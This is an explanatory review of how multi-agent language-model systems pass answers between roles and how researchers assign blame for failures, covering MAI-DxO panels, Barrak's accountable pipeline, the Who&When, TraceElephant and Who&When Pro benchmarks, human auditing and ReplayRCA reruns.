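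The consensus arrangement differed most clearly from the others, but the differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five arrangements make ten pairs, and with that many comparisons one pair can easily look different by chance. Three of the five predictions that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov made in advance came out in the expected direction. A hundred forecasts by one model are too few to settle whether seeking consensus does harm, and betting questions differ from medical ones. The experiment is more useful as a design that researchers could repeat with clinical cases.

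### Keeping a minority view alive

The simplest protection is to collect opinions independently. The ensemble version of MAI-DxO does this by keeping its panels separate until the end. With o3, it reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for a single panel, and its improvement over o3 alone was statistically significant. It also cost $7,184 per case, compared with $4,735 for a single panel, so some of the gain may come from the additional tests. The weak point is the last step, when another panel chooses the final diagnosis and could discard a correct answer that only one earlier panel reached. A good record would therefore keep each panel's answer.

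A written list of alternatives also helps. Erdheim-Chester disease was second on the list when the IgG4 result came back, so the panel had another candidate ready and did not need to defend its first choice. The list holds only three diseases, however, so it does not help with a disease ranked fourth or lower.

A dissenting role also needs some power. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Stewardship can veto a test, but Dr. Challenger can only point out problems and propose tests. For serious diagnoses, a designer could prevent the panel from committing to a diagnosis until it has answered Dr. Challenger's objections. This would cost money and could lead to needless biopsies if the objections were poor. Automatically asking the panel whether it is sure is a weaker safeguard, because the question contains no specific objection and the same model answers it.

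None of these measures removes mistakes that come from the model itself. To address those, Dr. Challenger could run on a model from a different company. MAI-DxO works with models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Nori and colleagues ran each panel on a single model. Different models may still have learned the same errors from similar texts, so a mixed panel would need its own test.

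Reid and colleagues recommend simulations, comparisons with simpler baselines and deliberate attempts to make a system fail. To apply this to a diagnostic panel, testers could put a plausible but wrong diagnosis at the top of the list and count how often the panel recovers, then put a correct one there and count how often the panel abandons it. The panel could also give the physician its second-ranked disease, and the strongest evidence for it, along with the diagnosis. For the woman with Erdheim-Chester disease, the second-ranked disease would probably have been lymphoma, which was second in the panel's last written ranking.

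## A planner, an executor and a critic with every handoff recorded

The published accuracy figures for MAI-DxO give only the net effect of the panel's discussion. Barrak had three agents answer the same question in turn and stored all three answers. Anyone who knows the correct answer can then see where a mistake began and whether a later agent corrected it.

The planner receives only the question and proposes an answer. The executor receives the question and the planner's answer, then gives its own answer. The critic receives the question and both earlier answers, and its answer becomes the final one. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrak tested eight of the 27 ways to assign these models to the three roles. Three of the eight used the same model in every role, and the other five used a mixture.

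All the questions were multiple-choice. They came from LogiQA (283 logic questions), AGIEval (263 questions from exams such as the American SAT) and PythonIO (127 questions). PythonIO, introduced in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (2024), tests whether a model can predict a program's output. Barrak treats it as a test of code generation, but the agents did not have to write any code.

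Each of the eight assignments ran in two versions. In the "simple pipeline", agents passed on only the question and a one-letter answer. The "accountable pipeline" checked each agent's output, passed it on in a consistent format and recorded it. Each model also answered the questions alone.

### The blame rule

A repair occurs when an agent's answer is right and the previous agent's answer was wrong. A harm occurs when an agent's answer is wrong and the previous agent's was right. If the final answer is right, no agent is at fault. If it is wrong, the first of these rules that applies settles where the error began:

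1. If the executor was right, the critic is at fault.
2. If the planner was right, the executor is at fault.
3. If neither was right, the planner is at fault.

Four short sequences show how this works:

| Planner | Executor | Critic | Repairs and harms | Agent at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Executor repairs | None |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor harms | Executor |
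| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Executor repairs, critic harms | Critic |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | Planner |

In the second and fourth sequences, the critic misses an error passed to it but receives no blame, although in the second it had also received the planner's correct answer. A critic that copied every answer from the executor would therefore never be blamed. The rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, by contrast, can assign blame to a checking agent for such a miss.

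In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, review 100 solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It rejected only two, although 48 were wrong. The review changed none of the final answers and doubled the number of tokens used.

The fourth sequence is also ambiguous, because the question may have been too hard for all three agents. In that case, replacing the planner might not help.

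### Where the 36 points came from

Barrak reports that structured, accountable handoffs raised accuracy by up to 36.22 percentage points. The largest gain was on PythonIO, where three Claude agents scored 61.42% in the simple pipeline and 97.64% in the accountable one. Recording answers and assigning blame afterwards cannot change the answers, so something else about the accountable pipeline must have produced the gain.

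The planner's accuracy helps narrow this down because the planner answers before any handoff. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when one model plays every role. The planner column averages over all accountable pipelines in which that model was the planner.

| Benchmark | Model | Alone | As planner | Simple pipeline | Accountable pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PythonIO | GPT-4o | 69.3 | 89.0 | 73.2 | 89.0 |
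| | Claude | 53.5 | 96.1 | 61.4 | 97.6 |
| | Gemini | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| AGIEval | GPT-4o | 43.7 | 59.5 | 57.4 | 77.2 |
| | Claude | 58.2 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| | Gemini | 92.4 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| LogiQA | GPT-4o | 67.5 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| | Claude | 79.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| | Gemini | 84.5 | 84.8 | 81.3 | 85.2 |

Claude scored 53.54% on PythonIO when working alone and 96.06% as planner, although it had only the question to work from in both cases. The executor and critic then added about 1.6 points, or two questions, so nearly all of the gain came before the first handoff. With GPT-4o, the executor and critic added nothing overall on PythonIO.

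Different prompts or answer formats could explain such a jump. GPT-4o alone cost a median of $0.0009 per PythonIO question. At $0.02 per 1,000 output tokens, that pays for at most 45 tokens, too few for much step-by-step reasoning. If the planner's prompt gave the model room to reason, its score would be higher. Claude's answers cost enough for up to 360 tokens, so it probably did reason, yet it scored lower than GPT-4o. Perhaps a length limit cut off some replies before the final letter, or the scoring program misread them.

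Research on answer formats has found effects of this size without any handoffs. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), the small model GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems when it could answer freely, but only 10% when it had to enter its answer directly into a form for another program, with no space to reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to set out its reasoning in a detailed structured format, mostly because it ran out of space. But *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that structured formats caused little or no loss for most recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Structure alone is also unlikely to explain Barrak's results, since the more structured pipeline did better, and lack of room to reason fits them more closely.

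The mixed pipelines provide better evidence that the handoffs help. In the simple pipelines on PythonIO, the score depended almost entirely on the last model. Pipelines ending with Gemini scored 99.21%, those ending with GPT-4o 72% to 73%, and those ending with Claude 61% to 64%. When two Gemini agents preceded GPT-4o, it evidently replaced many of their correct answers with wrong ones. The accountable version of that pipeline scored 98.43%, about 9 points more than GPT-4o's score as planner. The handoff therefore seems to have preserved some correct answers that GPT-4o would have missed, though leaving GPT-4o out would have preserved them too.

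On AGIEval, the other exception, the all-GPT-4o pipeline finished almost 18 points above GPT-4o's average as planner, so the later agents helped. Barrak did not compare this with taking a vote among three independent attempts, which might have produced the same gain.

GPT-4o did better in the simple pipeline than alone on all three benchmarks in the table, so Barrak's conclusion that unstructured pipelines degrade performance does not hold for that model.

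A developer who can use the best model has little reason to use the pipeline. The all-Gemini pipeline beat Gemini alone by 1.14 points on AGIEval (three questions) and 0.71 points on LogiQA (two questions), and tied with it on PythonIO. Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That team tied with Gemini alone on two benchmarks and scored 0.7 points lower on LogiQA.

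The paper reports its best LogiQA result, from two Gemini agents followed by GPT-4o, as 85.51% in the text and 82.28% in the table. The text is probably right, since 242 correct answers out of 283 is 85.51% and no whole number of correct answers gives 82.28%. Even the higher figure represents only three more correct answers than Gemini gave alone.

### Repair, harm and the agent to replace

The stage-by-stage records are useful even if the handoffs contributed little to the accuracy. On AGIEval, for example, GPT-4o had an error rate of 40.49% as planner, compared with 13.43% for Claude and 7.35% for Gemini. The order was the same on LogiQA (28.62%, 22.03% and 15.19%) and on PythonIO (11.02%, 3.94% and 0.79%). A developer would know from these figures to replace GPT-4o as planner first, but could not have learned that from the final accuracy of a mixed pipeline.

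Barrak also reports how often each model repaired or harmed an answer. The counts below follow from the percentages:

| Model and role | Repairs | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude as executor | 10.01% (79 of 789) | 0.25% (2) |
| GPT-4o as executor | 2.28% (12 of 526) | 1.33% (7) |
| Gemini as executor | 1.27% (10 of 789) | 0.25% (2) |
| GPT-4o as critic | 5.20% (41 of 789) | 0.89% (7) |
| Claude as critic | 3.04% (16 of 526) | 1.90% (10) |
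| Gemini as critic | 2.66% (21 of 789) | 0.25% (2) |

Barrak describes these rates as totals for all the experiments, but they match whole numbers of questions only for AGIEval. They are also shares of all questions, including those where the previous agent had made no mistake. An executor that follows a good planner has few errors to repair, so its repair rate will be low however capable it is. A fairer measure is

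repair rate = repairs / questions that the previous agent got wrong

By a rough calculation that assumes each planner made the same number of errors in each of its pipelines, Claude as executor repaired about 49% of the errors it inherited, Gemini 14% and GPT-4o 8%. This puts Gemini above GPT-4o instead of below it. The comparison still favours Claude, because many of the errors it inherited came from GPT-4o, while most of those Gemini inherited came from another Gemini agent.

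GPT-4o's high repair rate as critic calls for similar caution. Most of its repairs probably came in the all-GPT-4o pipeline, since the two pipelines that began with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o finished no higher than Gemini's average as planner. The repair rate is therefore weak evidence for putting GPT-4o after two stronger models.

### What the extra agents cost

According to Barrak, accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models and were roughly 8 to 10 times slower. The slowdown estimate compares light setups, which took about 2 seconds, with heavy ones, which took 20 to 25. Gemini, the baseline, took 11 to 15 seconds per question on its own, so a heavy pipeline took only about twice as long.

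Most of the extra cost probably comes from running three agents instead of one, since storing three short answers costs little. Barrak would have had to compare the accountable pipelines with the simple ones to measure how much recording the handoffs adds.

Using more agents can be worthwhile on harder problems, though it takes many more tokens. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner, an executor and a reviewer on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. The team solved 85.2%, compared with 78.8% for a single agent that could also retry after a failure, but used about 400,000 tokens per problem, more than eight times as many. On the two easiest levels, teams of agents gained at most about 2 points, while on difficult levels the three-role team gained about 10 to 16.

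### What three stored answers leave out

Barrak counts a harm only when a later agent turns a correct answer into a wrong one. A wrong answer from an early agent can also mislead a later agent that would have been right alone, but this isn't counted as a harm because both recorded answers are wrong.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave an agent the same question and evidence with and without a message from an earlier agent. The message overturned 297 of the 2,667 answers (11.1%) that the agent got right without it. For one combination of model and benchmark, the figure was 32%. In 77 of 82 cases they examined, the agent had copied the specific wrong answer in the message. Telling the agent to prioritize the evidence did not help. Hiding every message would be a poor solution because the correct ones often helped.

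Developers cannot detect this kind of harm from an ordinary log, because the log doesn't include the answer the later agent would have given alone. For a sample of cases, they could also run the executor without the planner's answer and store both results.

Barrak's flags also don't distinguish a wrong answer that stays the same from one that changes to another wrong answer, which is common. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that between 53% and 94% of the changes agents made to earlier answers produced a wrong answer, depending on the model, task and method. Nearly all of these changes replaced an answer that was already wrong, so the figures don't mean that revision usually does damage. GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points from debate on one set of competition problems even though 84% of its changes produced a wrong answer. Storing the answers themselves, and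 not just whether they were right, would distinguish an agent that detected a problem from one that didn't.

The record needs more detail when a critic only comments on an answer and another agent decides whether to change it. In the mathematics tests by Yang and colleagues, 86% of the critic's warnings pointed to a real error, but useful criticism changed the executor's next answer only about a third of the time. When three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it, useful criticism changed it 93.5% of the time.

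An executor that ignores criticism can also make a bad reviewer look safe. Tanveer had the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite review its own solutions, and it rejected 18 of the 52 correct ones. As executor, it kept its answer in 15 of those cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. Counting only the correct answers that became wrong would therefore reveal just three of the reviewer's 18 mistaken rejections. A reviewer from another company's model family rejected only one correct answer and raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. Self-review raised it to 58%, but with 100 problems the difference between the two reviewers could be due to chance.

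### Working without an answer key

Every flag in Barrak's method depends on knowing the correct answer, which an insurer doesn't have when a claim arrives. As substitutes, Barrak suggests unit tests, verifier agents and checks on whether a model answers consistently.

A failed test is better evidence that work is wrong than a passed test is that it is right. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the checks that ten agents ran on their own command-line work with the official test results. When a check reported an error, the work was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks detected only 61% of wrong solutions, and 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. A pass is stronger evidence when most solutions are correct. If 95% of solutions were correct, about 98% of those that passed the same checks would be correct, though the checks would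 still miss 39% of the wrong ones.

Agreement among several models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten models judge which of two responses was better and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. They convert a group of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

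Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.206 therefore count as about 3.5 independent judges (10 / 2.85). Three stronger judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. This measures how much independent evidence the judges provide, not how accurate their vote is. Still, a developer who treated the three judges' unanimous answer as correct would record no error in the cases where all three were wrong.

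Random checks by people are more dependable. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated such an audit of GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of exam-style questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence and sampling each group in proportion to its size. With 200 human labels, the estimate of accuracy was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points. Using people to calibrate a model judge instead would have needed fewer human labels in only 6 of 56 model pairings, even under favourable assumptions.

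Models can still help choose what people check. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines model judges with random human audits. Its estimates remained valid when the judges were biased or shared most of their errors, because validity depends on the random audits. Better judges only reduce the number of human labels needed.

An insurer could apply this to a pipeline by having specialists review a random sample of closed claims and comparing their conclusions with each agent's stored output. Finding rare harms would require a larger or more selective sample, because at a harm rate of 0.25%, a random sample of 200 claims would more often than not contain none.

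A later agent can repair or harm a claim only by changing its conclusion, so specialists can use the handoff records to sample changed and unchanged claims separately. Suppose later agents changed the conclusions of 600 out of 10,000 claims. Specialists could review 100 of those 600 and 100 of the other 9,400, choosing at random within each group. If a later agent had spoiled 20 of the 100 changed claims, the estimated harm rate would be 20% × 6%, or 1.2% of all claims. Specialists could use the unchanged claims to estimate how often every agent accepted the same mistake.

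Claims are harder to audit than multiple-choice questions because each agent does different work, so the intake agent's summary, the policy agent's finding and the calculation agent's payment each need their own standard of correctness. A specialist who compared the skylight claim's summary with the policy schedule would find the misread date. But a sample of 200 out of 10,000 claims would probably not include that claim, and the decision to refuse it would stand.

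## Who&amp;When and TraceElephant: finding the responsible agent in a log

Barrak could tell right answers from wrong ones at every stage because all three agents answered the same multiple-choice question. Most logs are harder to check. For example, one agent might write a plan, another search the web, and a third run code, with a wrong final answer after fifty steps. Someone then has to read through the log and decide which agent made the mistake, and at which step.

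Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed using a language model to find the agent responsible for a failure, and built a benchmark, Who&When, to test how well this works. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of the runs. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with fixed roles. The tasks are questions for a general assistant that require web searches, reading files and some calculation. For each run, three experts decided which agent was at fault, at which step, and why.

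### What counts as a decisive error

A long run usually contains several mistakes, and many of them do no harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the one to look for with a thought experiment. Suppose agent i had acted correctly at step t. If the failed run would then have succeeded, the mistake is a decisive error. Let τ be the original run and τ(i,t) the corrected one, and let Z be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Then

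Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0, and otherwise Δ(i,t) = 0

Several steps can pass this test. If a planner misreads a date and a checker overlooks it, correcting either agent would save the run. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest:

(i*, t*) = the pair with Δ(i,t) = 1 and the smallest t

Zhang and colleagues assume that when a step is corrected, the later actions become correct too. Suppose a planner misreads a date and a calculation agent later makes an unrelated arithmetic error. Correcting only one of these errors would still leave a wrong payment, so without the assumption the run would have no decisive error.

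But the clause also makes the test much weaker because, taken literally, the definition makes the first mistake of any kind the decisive error. Suppose an agent misspells a name in a search at step 2 and repeats the search correctly at step 3, and another agent makes the mistake that causes the run to fail at step 9. If step 2 and everything after it were correct, the run would succeed, so the harmless misspelling counts as the decisive error.

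Some later papers drop the clause. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, keep everything before the corrected step fixed and suppose that the system continues from there. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a cause, but language models are partly random, so the same correction might lead to success in one rerun and not the next.

The annotators' written guideline differed from both versions. It asked for the "most serious" mistake, which in the example is the one at step 9. They judged the runs by reading them, without rerunning anything. The work took dozens of hours, and the experts marked some labels as uncertain and settled those by discussion. A model that disagrees with a label may therefore be wrong, or it may have applied the formula more literally than the expert did.

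### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to search a log. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers the decisive error. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this with that half until one step is left.

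Each method has a weakness that grows with the length of the log. Some of the Magentic-One logs have more than 100 steps, which is a lot of text for a model to read all at once. The step-by-step method ends at the first false alarm. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless steps, it would reach an error at step 30 only about 23% of the time (0.95²⁹). Binary search needs seven decisions for a log of 128 steps, but it cannot recover from a wrong one. If each decision were right 80% of the time, it would find the error in about 21% of such logs (0.8⁷).

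The all-at-once method was the most accurate at naming the responsible agent, at 53.5%, while the step-by-step method was the most accurate at naming the step, at 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

The score for naming the right agent is less useful than it looks, because a log in Who&When involves only about four to six agents on average, and a model can name the right one while pointing to the wrong action. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given each log all at once, named the right agent in 59.8% of the Magentic-One logs and the right step in 6.9%. It therefore had the wrong step in most of the cases where it had the right agent. A developer who acted on those answers would often rewrite that agent's instructions to prevent a mistake other than the one that caused the failure.

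### What the agent saw

The logs in Who&When show what each agent wrote but not everything it received, so a reader may be unable to tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never received it, as with the missing username format in the AppWorld run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases (about 39), a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone. Some of the benchmark's labels may therefore be informed guesses.

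Chen, Wang and colleagues, who published that estimate in April 2026, built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, to supply what was missing. It has 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. A small program between the agents and the language model copied every request and reply, so nobody had to change the agents themselves. The record has three parts:

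| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Whole run | Task and instructions; name of the system; each agent's prompt and tools; the system's design and code |
| Input to each step | Step number; agent's name and number; everything the agent received, including earlier messages and text added by the system |
| Output of each step | The agent's reply; for a tool call, the tool's name, the values sent to it, its result and whether the call worked |

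To measure what each part of the record contributes, Chen and colleagues removed parts of it and had a GPT-4o agent look for the error. The agent could open individual steps as needed.

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and information on the whole run | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and reruns | 67% | 33% |

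Adding the inputs alone raised step accuracy by 6 points, adding the information on the whole run alone raised it by 2, and adding both raised it by 13. Accuracy in naming the agent rose by 3, 2 and 12 points respectively. The two kinds of information seem to help much more together, probably because an investigator has to know both what an agent's job was and what information it had to decide whether it made a mistake.

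Even when given the full record and either the correct answer to the task or the software tests that had failed, the agent named the right step in only 30% of cases. With the full record alone, its accuracy fell to 26%.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 52% for errors in the last third of the run but 8% for errors in the first third, where most of that system's decisive errors occurred. A bad plan can look reasonable until a later search fails. The misread date in the skylight claim was this kind of error.

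### What the reruns tested

For the last row of the table, the GPT-4o agent proposed up to three suspect steps. The system replayed the run up to each one, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked the next three steps for improvement. This raised step accuracy by 3 points, or about 7 of the 220 cases.

Chen and colleagues did not continue these reruns to the end of the task, because many failures came from the design of the whole system and correcting one step might not have made the task succeed. The reruns therefore tested whether a correction helped locally, but not whether the error was decisive. The next section covers ReplayRCA, which scores a diagnosis by what happens when the task is rerun.

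A rerun can also mislead if it doesn't accurately restore the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found several methods that restart agents partway through a run, but none that reported how closely the restored run matched the original. They measured this match on 24 saved states of a simulated environment, using a fixed script in place of a language model. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the restored copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases. When tools failed 20% of the time, the copies departed from it in 20 of the 24. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem.

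The cause was one missing item, the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched. The final outcome had been the same in all cases even before this fix, and they did not measure how such differences would affect a real model. Still, a log with enough detail to read may lack information needed to reproduce the run exactly.

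### One mistake, three blame rules

Suppose three agents prepare a letter ending a tenant's lease, which requires 60 days' notice. The planner reads the lease and writes that 30 days are enough. The executor drafts the letter with 30 days' notice. The critic has the lease in its input and is instructed to check every deadline against it, but it approves the letter. The tenant has to pay another month's rent.

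| Rule | Agent at fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Barrak | Planner | Neither the planner nor the executor had the right answer |
| Who&When | Planner | Its step is the earliest whose correction would have saved the run |
| TraceElephant | Critic | The run could still recover until the critic failed to do its job |

TraceElephant's formula looks for a point of no return:

t* = the earliest step t after which every possible continuation of the run fails

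The formula alone would place blame very late in the log, because almost any agent that can see the lease might happen to notice the mistake. Chen and colleagues therefore count an earlier mistake as recoverable only if a later agent has the explicit job of catching it.

A developer who follows the rule in Who&When would work on how the planner reads leases, while one who follows the rule in TraceElephant would work on the critic. Both repairs are worth making, but a single label identifies only one of them. An organisation that wants to learn from the failure would do better to record both where the mistake began and which checks should have stopped it.

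The choice of rule matters even more if the planner and the critic come from different suppliers, because it then determines which supplier appears to be at fault, even when everyone agrees on what happened. The parties would need to agree on a rule before anything goes wrong. Under TraceElephant's rule, adding a critic lowers the planner's fault count, because the rule attributes to the critic any mistakes it should have caught. The number of faults per agent therefore depends on how the designer divided the duties as well as on how good the agents are.

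None of the three rules can be used to hold a person responsible. If the designer told the critic to check deadlines but never gave it the lease, the critic could not have done its job. Blaming the planner would be fair but incomplete, because the missing check was the designer's mistake, and a label that must name an agent cannot record that.

### When there is no single culprit

Both benchmarks assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. That suits a pipeline, but not a system like Anthropic's Research, where several subagents search at the same time. Suppose one subagent leaves out a director of Apple while another leaves out a director of Microsoft. Correcting only one mistake leaves the combined list wrong. Neither mistake is meaningfully earlier, so the clause about later actions doesn't help. A person reading the log would report both errors, but the definition allows only one.

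Runs with several errors are common. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined TRAIL, a set of 143 traces in which annotators could mark as many errors as they found. About 81% of the traces had more than one error, and the average was four.

Experts also disagree about which step to blame. TraceElephant's three annotators first worked independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, so the final labels are unanimous even for cases that were unclear at first.

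*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should keep experts' disagreements about which step caused a failure. Three experts labelled every step of 289 runs as a cause of failure or not, with a reason and a description of what the agent should have done. They differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst blamed an early decision to write code because they expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted that decision and blamed a later step. The paper ranks steps by how many experts marked them as causes, so that a developer can start with the ones everybody considers wrong.

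They also claim that language models are better at finding errors than Who&When suggests, and that scores are low because the benchmark accepts only one correct answer. When they asked a model the same question several times, it gave different answers, many of which matched some expert's view. Their claim is plausible, though a match is also more likely when the model gets several attempts and several answers count as correct. Their approach would be useful for a disputed claim or diagnosis, because three reasoned opinions would show the people involved where the disagreement lies, while a single label would make the matter look settled.

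### Always naming the last step

How people label failures can also make a useless method look good. Naagarajan and Streif studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which a single agent serves simulated airline or retail customers. Most failures in τ-bench are omissions, where the agent gives up and hands the customer to a human although it could still have completed the task. No step made failure unavoidable, so the convention is to label the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run.

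On three sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step matched the labelled step 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than this rule on all three because it tended to pick an earlier cause. Mistral-Small-24B found the labelled step in 41% of one set of airline runs. When Naagarajan and Streif told it that giving up counted as the decisive step, its accuracy rose to 85%. On a second set, the same hint raised its accuracy from 5% to 31%. Much of what looked like poor reading came from a different definition of "decisive".

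Naagarajan and Streif also replayed failed runs to check whether each had a point of no return, an action after which the correct result was out of reach. In the largest group they examined, only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one, and the proportion varied from 0% to 87% across agents and benchmarks. In those 66 failures, the decisive step was typically in the middle of the run, and the last-step rule did little better than chance. In many failed runs, no single action ruined the outcome, so any step labelled the decisive error is chosen by convention.

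They recommend reporting how much a method gains over the best rule that looks only at position:

gain = method's accuracy − accuracy of always naming the first, middle or last step

This shortcut works less well on Who&When. The best positional rule finds the right step in 16% of the CaptainAgent runs and 12% of the Magentic-One runs. But the best method in the original study found it in only 8.8% of the Magentic-One runs, so always naming the last step would have been more accurate.

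### The best results of late 2026

Methods have improved considerably since then. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong final answer and traces which earlier outputs it relied on. A language model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error arose and where later agents passed it on or corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. The two searches produce up to four candidate errors, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

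Jin and colleagues instead use a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while reading the log. They trained a small network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the root cause of a failure. The method requires an open model, because companies do not normally give outsiders access to the internal states of closed ones.

The table compares how often each method identified the right step. Liao and colleagues tested their method only on Who&When, and the other figures come from Jin and colleagues. GPT-5.6 Luna is an OpenAI model from July 2026.

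| Method | Who&When, CaptainAgent | Who&When, Magentic-One | TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% | 12.6% | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 29.4% | 15.9% | 63.6% |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% | – | – | – |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 91.4% |

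Both new methods find the right step far more often than positional rules do. On Who&When, Liao and colleagues' method beats the best such rule by about 34 percentage points on CaptainAgent runs and 21 on Magentic-One runs. Its lead over earlier methods is smaller. On the Magentic-One runs, it found 19 of 58 errors, while the best previous method found 17.

Some of the improvement may come from fitting the benchmark's conventions for assigning blame. Liao and colleagues give the model principles for dividing responsibility, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. These principles may be sensible, but different principles would score better on a benchmark with different blame rules. Their best results also came from GPT-4o, an old model. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs fell from 50% to about 40%, so switching to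 a newer model does not reliably help.

The 91.4% in the last column comes from a different kind of benchmark. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,326 deliberately caused failures. For each one, the researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserted an error there and let the run fail, so the location of the error is known. This removes the main objection of In and colleagues, and the results partly support them. GPT-5.6 Luna found 63.6% of these errors when it read the logs step by step, about twice its score on the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When. It found only 33.3% when it read each log all at once.

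The benchmark is also easier because there are fewer steps to choose from. A random guess is right about a quarter of the time, compared with 6% for the Magentic-One runs in Who&When. Jin and colleagues also trained their network on other failures from the same benchmark, and an inserted error may stand out more than one an agent makes by itself. The 27% to 45% on naturally occurring failures is a better guide to what a developer can expect.

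A method that usually gets the exact step wrong could still produce a useful shortlist. On the CaptainAgent runs in TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' network had the right step in its top five 78% of the time. But five random guesses might include the right step perhaps up to 63% of the time, if one guess is right 12.6% of the time, so the shortlist saves less reading than one might expect from the 78% figure.

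Imperfect diagnoses can also help developers improve a system. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to find errors. The model identifies the right step in only 37% of the CaptainAgent runs and 21% of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When, yet its feedback improved the performance of other agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. A developer can try a suggested change on many tasks and keep it only if results improve. The tenant with the extra month's rent has only one case, so a diagnosis that is probably wrong is of little use until somebody checks it against the lease.

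## ReplayRCA: testing a diagnosis by rerunning the work

A diagnosis that names the decisive error in a failed run is a prediction, unproven until someone reruns the work. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests such predictions by returning the run to the step blamed for the failure, changing one action and letting the agent finish the job. A diagnosis scores well if the agent then succeeds more often than it would have without the change, whether or not an expert would have picked the same step.

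### One changed action

The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulation of an online shop's back office. A single agent, called the worker, handles jobs such as compensating customers for late deliveries and refunding recalled products. It can read documents, look up orders, issue refunds and send emails. When it finishes, an ordinary program checks the result, including the exact amount of every refund.

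If the run fails this check, the test has four steps:

1. Another model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run. It learns that the run failed, but not why, and names one step and one replacement action.
2. The software restores the simulation to its state just before that step. To do this, it repeats all the earlier actions and confirms that each gives exactly the same result as before.
3. The software carries out the replacement action, and the worker continues alone from there. This happens five times, because the worker's later choices are partly random.
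4. The software does the same five times with the worker's original action.

The score, causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = (1/5) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/5) Σ Yⱼ(t, a)

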